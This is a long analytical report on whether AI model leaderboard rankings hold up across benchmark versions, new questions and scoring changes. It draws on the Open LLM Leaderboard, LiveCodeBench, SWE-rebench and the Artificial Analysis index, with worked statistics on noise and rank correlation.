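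Recent language-model benchmarks with published stability checks rank models less consistently than ImageNet. *FlavourBench* (2026), a set of cooking tasks, ranks 27 models on two separate panels of 267 tasks each, with a rank correlation of 0.80 between the panels. With all 534 tasks, only 101 of the 351 pairs of models differ significantly. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), which has 899 questions, reports an average tau of 0.89 between the top ten on the full test and on random halves of it. That figure overstates the stability of the ranking, because the full test contains each half. Even with all 899 questions, the benchmark cannot separate models less than about 2 points apart.

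### Do ranks carry over better than scores?

The ImageNet replication used the same classes and source of pictures as the original. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) made a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could. Like ImageNet, it has 1,000 classes with 1,000 pictures each, but the classes are unrelated to ImageNet's, and a program chose the pictures by their web captions, with no human checking. A classifier correctly identified which of the two datasets a picture came from 97% of the time.

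They took nine designs that had marked advances on ImageNet between 2012 and 2022, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and trained each from scratch on the new pictures. They fixed an equal tuning budget for every design in advance, to avoid adjusting the settings until the ImageNet order reappeared. The best accuracy fell from about 85% on ImageNet to about 60% on the new pictures, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. Their improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same on both datasets, with a correlation of 0.99.

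Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a benchmark's main purpose is to rank models reliably, and that its scores need not carry over to other data. Their nine designs came out years apart, which makes it much easier for the order to match. A few had close scores, such as ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, and Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that they cannot reliably separate models with overlapping error bars. When they trained the designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped.

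In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) assess the claim with validity theory, the part of psychological testing concerned with which conclusions a test score can support. They separate three steps: from the score on ImageNet's test images to the score on more images of the same kind, then to other image benchmarks, and finally to image classification in general. They find the second step weak for scores, which drop sharply after small changes in the data, and much stronger for ranks. Their evidence includes ImageNot and the replication.

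About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, but the benchmark accepts only one. When researchers regraded models against labels that allowed several answers, the gaps between models shrank.

Ranks carry over less well to images not collected from the web. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, retrained 19 ImageNet models for six practical tasks, including identifying animals in camera-trap photos and diagnosing eye disease. Across all 19, which scored from 57% to 83% on ImageNet, models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on the tasks. Among those above 70%, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and task performance ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across tasks.

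Comparing a narrower range of models lowers any correlation, and noise may have lowered this one further, since the eye-disease test has only 732 images. But the models had not reached the limit of that task, because training with altered copies of the images and with extra data improved the scores, although moving from ResNet-50 to the larger ResNet-152 did not. ImageNet rank would have been little help to a buyer choosing a model to read eye scans from among those with ImageNet accuracy above 70%.

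Some evidence on language models is similar. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in existing benchmarks and found that accuracy changed but the order of the models stayed largely the same. Rewording is a mild change, though, because it keeps the subject matter and the answers.

The ImageNet models were also unusually alike. Of the 67 in the replication, 64 were convolutional neural networks, which process an image in small overlapping patches, and all were trained on the same task with the same pictures. Companies train language models on different and often secret collections of text, so one model may have been trained on far more questions of the kind a benchmark uses than another.

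Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 language models on each of 24 benchmarks. The average tau between the rankings on two benchmarks was 0.52. It rose to 0.76 when they first gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark. Unequal preparation therefore probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but a user of the models without that training still has to choose between conflicting rankings.

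*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls rankings the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks, but only for the ImageNet era. Language-model benchmarks often combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding weak models to that ranking can change the order of the top models.

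## Open LLM Leaderboard: replacing every test at once

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six tests, and in June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six on the same day. The company, which hosts freely downloadable AI models, had started the leaderboard a year earlier. According to Fourrier, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again*, its staff had been unable to reproduce the scores that developers published, which often came from prompts chosen to raise one model's score. The leaderboard gave every model the same questions in the same order. By mid-2024 it had ranked more than 7,000 models.

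### Why the old tests went

Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why the tests were replaced. Models had reached the human baseline on three of the old tests, including the exam questions of MMLU, which left little room to tell good models apart. Some models had also trained on the answers, because popular training data included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. MMLU contained wrong answers, and the GSM8K marking program had a fault that penalised wordy models.

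Leaked answers spread easily because users made many of the entries by merging and retraining earlier models, sometimes in more than 20 steps. Fourrier and colleagues describe models that accidentally inherited leaked answers from a parent model. They also suspect that users who chose parents by their benchmark scores got models that were better at those benchmarks and little else. Hugging Face made every submitted result public and permanent to discourage selective reporting, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes, but anyone could run the public tests privately before submitting.

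The new tests were:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer harder exam questions with ten choices | 10% |
| GPQA | Answer PhD-level science questions with four choices | 25% |
| MuSR | Solve murder mysteries and other puzzles of about 1,000 words | Varies by puzzle |
| MATH, level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from a set of school competitions | 0% |
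| IFEval | Follow explicit instructions, such as using a given keyword | 0% |
| BBH | Do 23 varied tasks, from logic to detecting sarcasm | Varies by task |

The new version lasted less than a year. By 13 March 2025 it had stopped taking submissions, with 4,576 models on the board, and Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it as archived.

### What happened to the order

The maintainers called five of the new top ten models "relatively stable": Qwen2-72B-Instruct (first), Llama 3 70B Instruct (second), Yi-1.5-34B-Chat (fourth), Command R+ (fifth) and Smaug-72B (sixth). Elsewhere in the table, some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to the news article *Challenging Human-Level Models*.

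Neither figure shows how much of the order held. If one model in a table of 100 falls 59 places and the 59 models below it each move up one, Spearman's rho between the old and new orders is still 0.98. The announcement doesn't give a rank correlation between the two versions, but Hugging Face has kept both sets of results online, the old ones in its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive*, so anyone could calculate it for the models that appear in both.

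Luck in which questions were asked probably can't explain a 59-place move. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, analysed 395 models on the old version's 28,659 questions. Of the 394 gaps between neighbouring models, 391 were not significant, and the median gap was 0.17 standard errors. At that rate, two models a dozen places apart differ by about two standard errors, so a new set of similar questions could plausibly reverse their order, while models 59 places apart differ by about ten. These are rough estimates, because models are packed more tightly in some parts of the table than in others.

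The new tests also overlap more than their descriptions suggest. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the six scores contain only about 1.7 independent signals. BBH and MMLU-Pro rank the models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman's rho of 0.96. If scores follow a normal distribution, about 9% of model pairs are ordered differently on the two tests. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), rho is 0.88 and the share of pairs ordered differently is about 15%, since a narrower range of models is harder to rank.

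Some of the old order probably carried over for the same reason, since Hugging Face found that scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA correlated reasonably well with scores on the old MMLU. IFEval is the most distinctive of the six tests, because removing it lowers the number of independent signals the most. Its format favours models trained to chat over models that have only learned to continue text, so adding it would lift chat models on every rerun, which is a version effect.

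### Marks lost to formatting

The old GSM8K marking program treated a colon as the end of an answer, so if a model began with a phrase like "Here is the calculation:", the program could ignore everything after it. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K for this reason and then did well on the new mathematics test.

A model that deserved 60% on GSM8K but scored zero lost ten points from its average across the six tests, which is probably enough to move it dozens of places. The zero was a grading error, and the same program would have repeated it on every rerun, so it reflected neither bad luck nor a lack of skill. When the test changed, these models rose in rank, and this version effect brought them closer to their true order.

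Other models went the opposite way, from high scores on GSM8K to almost zero on MATH. Leaked GSM8K answers would produce this pattern, and so would a lack of skill at MATH's competition problems, which are much harder than GSM8K's school problems. If answers leaked, tuning to the test inflated the old rank. If the models lacked the skill, both ranks were fair, and the change is a version effect because the new test measures something different.

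Formatting may also have been a cause. The new test had its own rule that a model must end its solution with a set sentence containing the answer. In 2024 the maintainers noticed that chat models sometimes did much worse on MATH than the models they were built from, and suspected that chat training had made them too wordy.

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the program that checked the leaderboard's math answers. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the old checker rejected correct answers if they were not given in the expected sentence, and did not treat 1/3 and 0.333333 as equal. The new program, Math-Verify, accepts such answers. Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024, and on average they were credited with 61 more of the 1,324 problems, a gain of 4.66 points. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores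 almost tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a box, a notation the old checker could not read.

The average gain adds less than a point to a six-test average, but gains varied widely. A model that gained 30 points on MATH gained five overall. The top four places on the leaderboard stayed the same, while many models further down rose by 200 places or more. Some of the models that scored near zero in June 2024 may therefore have already been solving problems, and they can't be separated from models with leaked answers or weak mathematics in the 2024 comparison.

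Whether formatting counts as skill depends on what the reader wants to know. Formatting matters to a company whose software expects answers in one exact form, but not to a reader looking for the model that is best at mathematics.

### What a point is worth

The old leaderboard averaged raw scores. The new one first puts every test on a scale where guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100. If guessing gets g percent, a raw score becomes

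normalised score = 100 × (raw score − g) / (100 − g)

One raw point is therefore worth 100 / (100 − g) normalised points, where g is the guessing rate in percent. This comes to 2 points on a test with two choices, 1.33 on GPQA, 1.11 on MMLU-Pro, and 1 on MATH and IFEval, where guessing scores zero. In an interview in InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison*, the maintainer Alina Lozovskaia said that the method gives more weight to harder tests, on which models score close to random. But the extra weight in the formula depends only on the guessing rate, so MATH gained none, although it was one of the two hardest tests.

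The maintainers show the effect on ranks with two invented models and two tests, one with open answers and one with two choices.

| | Open answers | Two choices, raw | Average, raw | Two choices, normalised | Average, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | −20, counted as 0 | 5 |

Model A leads on raw scores and model B on normalised ones. The order changes because of a rule that the maintainers mention only indirectly. B did worse than guessing on the second test, and the rule raises its normalised score there from −20 to 0. Without the rule, B's average would be −5 and A would still lead.

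Normalisation is a pure version effect, because the answers stay the same and only the arithmetic changes. On GPQA, Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.92 after normalisation, while the version without chat training scored 19.67. Normalisation widened the gap between them from about 11 points in raw accuracy to nearly 15.

The weight given to each test also affects how much the ranking depends on luck. When a leaderboard averages its tests equally, the shortest tests contribute most of the task-sampling noise. Yang and Chen measured this for five variants of a small Qwen model on two of the old tests, GSM8K (1,319 questions) and MMLU (14,042 questions). GSM8K had 8.6% of the questions but contributed about 91% of the noise variance in the average.

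The new leaderboard has the same problem. The main set of GPQA has 448 questions, so a model that gets 30% right has a standard error of 2.2 raw points, or 2.9 after normalisation. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so a model that gets 50% right has a standard error of about 0.5 after normalisation. GPQA would add about 30 times as much noise variance to the overall average as MMLU-Pro, so adding questions to MMLU-Pro would hardly make the ranking more reliable.

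### Rewording the questions

Rewording the questions can change the order of the models even when the tests, marking and weights stay the same. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on eight tasks. Four tasks came from BBH and four from LMEntry, a set of very easy language questions such as which of two words has more letters.

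For each question they drew 20 wordings at random from about 150 that people had checked, and shuffled any answer choices. They also asked each original question 20 times to average out run-to-run noise in both sets of scores. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score on the original wording differed systematically from the average over the rewordings, by up to 15 points in either direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording lowered one Llama model's score and raised those of a Qwen and a Gemma model, so its effect depended on the model.

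One BBH task asks how a typical person would judge cause and effect. With its original wording, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked above the 7-billion one, and the smallest Gemma model ranked above a larger one. Averaging over the rewordings reversed both pairs, giving the order Jo and Wilson expected from the models' sizes.

This is suggestive but thin evidence that rewording recovers the true order. It covers only two pairs of models on one task. The task has 146 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 4 points. Model size is also only a rough guide to ability. Jo and Wilson first described averaging over rewordings as a way to recover true accuracy, but in a later version they more cautiously call it a check on whether a conclusion survives a change of wording.

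Stronger models seem less sensitive to rewording, but their scores still change. With five rewordings per question, the scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shifted by up to about 8 points on a film-recommendation task and by somewhat more on GPQA.

Whether a wording effect is luck depends on how the makers choose the wording. If each question has its own randomly chosen phrasing, the effect is part of task-sampling noise and shrinks as questions are added. If one template covers the whole test, it favours the same models on every question, and adding questions doesn't reduce the effect. Changing the template then causes a version effect.

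How much the choice of prompt changes a ranking depends on which models get the good prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it. Each could reach or approach first place with its best prompt if its rivals had their worst. When the rivals kept their published scores instead, the best prompt moved the larger models far less.

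### Which models could be the best

Even if everyone agreed on the format, wording and weights, first place would still be partly luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, estimates how often the top score belongs to the best model by using data calibrated to the new version of the leaderboard and redrawing the questions. The reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time.

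Near-ties can produce numbers this low. If 35 models are almost equally good, the one that is slightly better than the rest will come first in about one test in 35. The winner may then be only a fraction of a point worse than the best model, so a user who picks it loses little. Near-ties matter more to a developer who claims a record, because another test would probably put a different model first.

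The paper's remedy is a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which replaces the single winner with a set of models that could be the best. (The tiers in the SWE-bench Verified section group models whose ranks overlap, which is a different question.) *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) uses a version that compares all the pairs at once. For a leaderboard it works like this:

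1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, and fill in the marks.
2. For every pair of models i and j, calculate the gap dᵢⱼ, which is j's score minus i's.
3. Draw a new set of questions with replacement, use it for all the models, and recalculate every gap. Repeat this thousands of times. The standard deviation of each redrawn gap is sᵢⱼ.
4. In each redraw, find how far every gap has moved from its value in step 2, divide by sᵢⱼ, and keep the largest result. The value that 95% of these maxima stay below is the threshold, c.
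5. Remove model i if any rival leads it by more than c × sᵢⱼ. The models that remain are the 95% set.

The set contains the truly best model about 95% of the time. The best model drops out only if some rival gains more than c standard errors on it by luck, and step 4 sets c so that a gain that large happens anywhere in the table only 5% of the time.

Testing every model on the same questions reduces how many questions it takes to tell two models apart. Across 40 pairs of models on the old leaderboard, Kotawala found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the same gap.

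The threshold rises with the number of models, because more pairs mean more chances for a large gap to arise by luck. It is the usual 1.96 for a single pair, about 2.6 for four models and about 3.3 for twelve. On the invented leaderboard, where the gap between two models has a standard error of 1.9 points, a model among twelve would leave the set only if a rival led it by about 6.2 points. The leader of twelve such models would on average be about 4 points above the mean, so around ten of the twelve would stay in the set. The threshold can be somewhat lower if each model is compared only with the best one instead of with every other.

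Across six tasks calibrated to the new leaderboard, the 95% sets in *The Leaderboard Lottery* held between 8 and 35 models and included the best model at least 95% of the time. Models in the same set aren't necessarily equally good, as *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* warns about its own sets. Some may be clearly worse than the leader on a longer test.

The method needs only the marks for each question, so the maintainers of any leaderboard could publish such sets immediately. The sets allow for luck in the choice of questions but not for errors in marking. Before February 2025, a 95% set for MATH could easily have left out a DeepSeek model because the checker could not read the model's boxed answers.

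## LiveCodeBench and other dated tests: does this month predict the next?

Hugging Face replaced all six of its tests in one day, but some benchmarks add questions gradually. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records each one's release date. Its public results cover 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025, about 44 a month. The dates let testers score a model only on problems released after its training ended, which it cannot have memorised.

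Because its problems are dated, LiveCodeBench is also the closest AI parallel to a fund's yearly returns. Anyone can run unchanged models on each month's new problems and check whether those that did well in March also did well in April. A tester can run a model on two years of monthly problems in one afternoon.

### Forecasting the next score

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, looked for the best way to predict a model's next score from its earlier ones. They used LiveCodeBench and 12 other dated collections, with tasks such as answering questions about old news articles, sorting patents by subject and rating software flaws. A task's date is usually the date of the text it is based on. They tested 13 open models from four families and ran the six Qwen models both with and without step-by-step "thinking", for a total of 19 entries.

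Scores drifted both up and down over the years. Two versions of GPT-5.6 scored lower on newer scientific papers than on older ones, but higher on newer news articles. An average over all years therefore mixes periods that were easier and harder for a model.

Thomas and colleagues compared that all-time average with forecasts that give recent scores more weight. The last-value forecast uses only the latest score. Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of the latest score and the previous forecast, so scores count for less as they get older. Chronos-2 is an AI model that predicts the next value in any series of numbers. The table shows each forecast's average error in percentage points.

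| Forecast | 12 collections, by year | 10 collections, by month | LiveCodeBench, by month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-time average | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Last value | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

On LiveCodeBench, using the last value as the forecast gave 45.1% less error than using the all-time average. The remaining error is about what luck in the choice of problems would produce. If a model solves half of 44 problems, its score has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and its scores in two such months would differ by about 8.5 points on average even if its true score stayed the same.

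If the models' true scores had held steady, the all-time average would have missed by only about 6 points. It missed by 15.5, so the true scores must have moved a lot from month to month. Some of that movement could come from older problems leaking into training data. But when Thomas and colleagues counted only the months after each model's training ended, the last-value forecast still cut the error by 39%, so the problems probably changed too.

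### A better forecast can pick a worse model

Suppose models A and B have averaged 70% and 68% over all past months. Last month's problems were hard, and they scored 57% and 59%. This month they score 58% and 56%. A forecast from the all-time average misses both scores by 12 points but correctly ranks A first, while the last-value forecast misses by 1 and 3 points but ranks B first.

The all-time average predicted the scores poorly because it missed the drop in both models' results, but a drop that all models share doesn't change their order. Thomas and colleagues therefore split each forecast error into a shared part, which is the average error across all 19 entries for the same collection and period, and an individual part, which is the rest and the only part that can affect the predicted ranking. The table shows how much each method reduced the error of the all-time average, before and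 after removing the shared part.

| Method | By year, all error | By year, individual error | By month, all error | By month, individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 35.1% | 25.5% | 19.8% | 3.3% |
| Chronos-2 | 37.1% | 23.0% | 38.2% | 23.3% |

In the dated collections, nearly all of the last-value forecast's monthly advantage was useless for ranking. Thomas and colleagues did not split the errors on LiveCodeBench, so the 45.1% advantage there may also be mostly shared across models.

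They also tested the forecasts on a buyer's choice of model. For every possible shortlist of a given size from the 19 entries, each method picked the model with the highest forecast. The optimal selection rate is the share of cases in which that model then scored highest. It falls for every method as the shortlist grows. With yearly scores, both the last-value forecast and Chronos-2 picked the best model more often than the all-time average did. With monthly scores, Chronos-2 still beat the all-time average, but the last-value forecast did worse.

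The selection rate treats a near miss as a complete failure, so Thomas and colleagues also measured regret, which is the accuracy gap between the chosen model and the best one. In the example with A and B, choosing B has a regret of 2 points. With yearly scores, the forecasts that favour recent data roughly halved the share of choices with a regret above 2 points. With monthly scores, the last-value forecast again did worse than the all-time average. (Both measures define the best model by its observed score, which includes luck, so even someone who knew every true score would sometimes fail.)

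The months probably gave worse results than the years because they contain fewer tasks. One collection of medical abstracts has 10,000 examples a year but only about 740 usable ones a month. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for a year and 1.8 for a month. The all-time average is less noisy than the latest month's score but may be out of date. Which one ranks the models better depends on whether the gaps between models change faster than the noise averages out.

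In one collection, where models sort research papers into 172 subjects by title, the gaps between models had clearly changed. The all-time average put Llama 3.1 70B first in all 11 years tested, but Qwen3-32B with thinking was the best model in 10 of them. Llama's lead in the average came from older papers and lasted for years after Qwen had overtaken it. A reversal that lasts this long is a version effect. Thomas and colleagues also found rank reversals between models of different sizes from the same family, between the thinking and non-thinking versions of a model, and between leading commercial models and open ones.

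### A repeat-winner table with real months

SWE-rebench (2026) publishes monthly scores on tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, taken from recent changes to GitHub projects. It runs each model several times with the same scaffold and prompts. It also lists a few commercial coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which use their own scaffolds.

The January 2026 scores, on 48 tasks, come from the news site AI-Radar (2026) and from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results. The February scores, on 57 new tasks, come from SWE-rebench's own site. Ten entries have scores for both months under the same settings.

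| Entry | January score | February score | January rank | February rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52.9% | 58.4% | 1 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | 51.0% | 64.4% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 60.0% | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 5 | 8 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 6 | 3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 41.3% | 58.7% | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 8 | 10 |
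| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 9 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 10 | 6 |

Three of January's top five stayed in the top five in February, and three of the bottom five stayed in the bottom five. The method used for mutual funds gives an odds ratio of (3 × 3) / (2 × 2) = 2.25 and a z of 0.63, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. With the same proportions, reaching 1.96 would take nearly 100 entries.

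For the full ranks, Spearman's rho is 0.52, and 13 of the 45 pairs (29%) changed order. Six of those reversals involve Claude Code. Without it, rho rises to 0.77, so one entry changes the apparent relationship between the two months from loose to fairly close.

Claude Code's fall may be due to changes in the benchmark. In February, SWE-rebench removed the 80-step limit from its shared scaffold, dropped the worked examples from the prompts, and told models the names of functions that some of the tests call. The first two changes would affect only models that use that scaffold. SWE-rebench also notes that tools like Claude Code sometimes stop to ask a question, which can end an automated run without a patch.

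Forecasting scores is different from forecasting ranks because all the models' scores can rise together. All ten entries did better in February, so a forecast that repeated each entry's previous score would have been too low by 14.7 points on average. After subtracting that shared rise, the average miss is 3.0 points. The new rules may have caused much of the rise, but a change of tasks alone can also move scores substantially. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 56.5% in December to 46.7% in January, before the rules changed.

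Noise also limits what we can learn from the table. SWE-rebench's published standard errors for February range from 0.5 to 2.8 points, but these must cover only differences between runs, because the choice of 57 tasks alone gives a model with a 60% score a standard error of about 6.5 points. Some of that error is common to all the models and so doesn't affect their order, but the ten entries span only 11 points in February.

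Making the same table for many pairs of months and adding up the counts could give a stronger result. The counts would not be independent, because the same models would appear repeatedly, so a bootstrap would have to redraw whole months. The list of models also changes. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 have January scores but no February scores. None of them was among January's weakest models, whereas the funds that disappear are mostly poor performers. The models' developers had probably released successors or were about to.

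SWE-rebench has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports a single set of 110 tasks for March, April and part of May 2026. This set is nearly twice as large as February's, which should cut the noise from the choice of tasks by about 28%, but it gives testers one period to compare instead of almost three.

### When neighbouring releases share questions

LiveBench replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so two consecutive releases share about five sixths of their questions. If a model was lucky on the shared questions in May, and its stored answers still count in June, the same luck raises its score in both months.

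If two releases of equal length share a fraction f of their questions, they also share that fraction of the task-sampling noise. The expected correlation between their scores is then

R + f × (1 − R)

instead of R. On the invented leaderboard, where R is 0.68, the correlation between neighbouring months rises to 0.95. The table applies the formula for reversed pairs to that leaderboard and to one where every model has the same true score.

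| Months between releases | Questions in common | Pairs reversed, invented leaderboard | Pairs reversed, pure luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/6 | 10% | 19% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 18% | 33% |
| 6 | None | 26% | 50% |

Neighbouring releases share most of their questions, so even if scores were pure luck, rankings would have a Kendall's tau of about 0.63 from one month to the next, which a reader could mistake for evidence of skill. If neighbouring releases have a correlation of c and share a fraction f of their questions, the reliability R is (c − f) / (1 − f). With the same overlap, a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours implies a correlation of only about 0.70 on entirely new questions.

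This assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones and that nobody reruns the models on the questions that stay. Rerunning them would add new run-to-run noise and lower the correlation a little. LiveBench also adds new task types and harder versions of old tasks, which can change the order of models for reasons other than luck. The safest comparison uses only questions that are new to each release, or releases at least six months apart.

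### Studies that report a stable order

Two recent studies report that their rankings hold on entirely or mostly fresh questions, but both tested very few models. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates updates to MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. Its software finds recent pictures online, writes questions about them and checks the answers. It produced about 5,900 new questions for about $30.

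Six models scored from 74% to 83% on the new questions. Spearman's rho between the old and new rankings was 0.83, which means two or three of the 15 pairs of models changed order. For individual skills, such as reading text in an image, the correlation was only 0.43.

Liu and colleagues then built the new test again, with Qwen models in place of GPT models for planning the tasks and collecting the pictures. Its rho with the old ranking was also 0.83. The two new versions, however, put the top three models in opposite orders:

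| Model | Version built with GPT | Version built with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 83.10% | 79.97% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 83.04% | 80.81% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.41% | 82.45% |

With 5,900 questions, the gap between two models has a standard error of about half a point. Qwen3-VL went from 2.7 points behind Qwen2.5-VL to 2.5 points ahead, too large a shift to come from luck in the choice of questions. The change of builder therefore caused a version effect, and Qwen3-VL may have gained from a test that related models had helped to make.

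*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) draws a new set of 1,000 questions for each test from a private bank of about 220,000 from Chinese university exams. An AI judge marks the answers, and each model's score is a percentage of the best model's. Five models ranked in the same order on three sets of 1,000 questions, one of 2,000 and one of 4,000.

Those five models were easy to rank because neighbours were 2.6 to 4.6 points apart on average, while the scores of the four models below the leader had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.3 points across the five tests. The main leaderboard has 17 models, and the median gap between neighbours is 0.7 points. Second to sixth place are all within one point. DeepSeek-V3, in fifth place, scored 96.5, 96.9 and 98.1 on the three sets of 1,000 questions, and a score of 98.1 would have put it second.

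Zhang and colleagues also compared six models' ranks on their test with those on two fixed public tests, C-Eval and AGIEval. They report a Spearman's rho of 0.66 for C-Eval, and 0.66 and 0.71 for the Chinese and English parts of AGIEval. But the ranks they list give 0.60 for C-Eval, with four of the 15 model pairs reversed, and 0.89 for AGIEval, with two reversed. Six models are too few to show much, and none of the reported correlations is statistically significant.

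They blame leaked questions for the disagreement, because models could often fill in missing words from the public tests. Their evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-V3 filled in more of C-Eval's gaps than Doubao-1.5-Pro did, yet DeepSeek-V3 ranked two places lower on C-Eval than on the private test, while Doubao ranked two places higher.

As the first section showed, a wide field makes the order look more stable. On MMLU, Oh found that the share of doubtful comparisons fell as the analysis widened from the top 10 models to the top 60. A study can also find that first place is stable without testing the rest of the order. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tested three scaffolds with four models on 300 newer GitHub tasks, and ran the best three combinations on all 1,319. The winning combination also led SWE-bench Verified, although it scored much lower on the new tasks.

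Rankings look less stable when the top models are closely matched. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) ranks 12 forecasting models, including Chronos-2, on new data every week. Four different models led during the four weeks it reports, and the paper concludes that performance changes as new data arrive. Luck could produce the same pattern. If the four leaders were equally good, and well ahead of the other eight, first place would change hands in three weeks out of four on average.

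## Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: one ranking, several versions in a year

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index changes both its questions and the kind of work it tests, while dated benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench change only the questions. The index has gone through ten versions in 2026, whereas Hugging Face replaced its leaderboard's tests once, in June 2024.

Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and VentureBeat reports that developers and business buyers follow its rankings closely. Its index is a weighted average of scores on several benchmarks:

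index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a model's score on one test, from 0 to 100, and each w is that test's weight. The weights add up to 1. Version 5.0, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October, has nine tests.

| Test | What the model does | Tasks | Runs of each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many source files | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
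| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Varied work at a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research at a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
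| HLE-Diamond | Expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

AA-Briefcase produces a rating like Arena's, not a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The test's leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, has a rating of 1,812, which becomes 65.6 out of 100 and adds 9.8 points to its index score. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so models added later can't change it.

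Claude Opus 5.5 leads three of the nine tests, and five other models lead the remaining six. The order at the top therefore depends on how much each test counts.

### How much luck is in the index

The table is enough for a rough estimate of the noise. By Wang's rule from the first SWE-bench Verified section, the gap between two models on the same N tasks has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is their accuracy. The leaders solve about 60% of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, so the gap between them has a standard error of 5.9 points on that test, or 0.9 index points at its weight of 15%. CritPt contributes about 0.75 index points, FrontierCode 0.65 and Terminal-Bench 0.6. The formula doesn't fit AA-Briefcase's ratings, and the remaining tests add little. Without AA-Briefcase, the combined standard error is about 1.5 index points.

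The formula assumes one run per task, so the repeated runs lower this figure, but AA-Briefcase has only 91 tasks, which raises it. The smallest lead that would separate two leading models is about 3 points. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one point in version 5.0, 58 to 57.

Artificial Analysis's own estimate of the uncertainty was smaller. For version 4.2, it gave a 95% interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. Those repeats don't measure the noise that comes from which tasks were sampled.

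As on the Open LLM Leaderboard, most of the noise comes from the small tests. FrontierCode, the two Terminal-Bench tests and CritPt have 308 of the 5,156 tasks but half of the weight, and they contribute about 95% of the noise variance in this estimate.

### The versions of 2026

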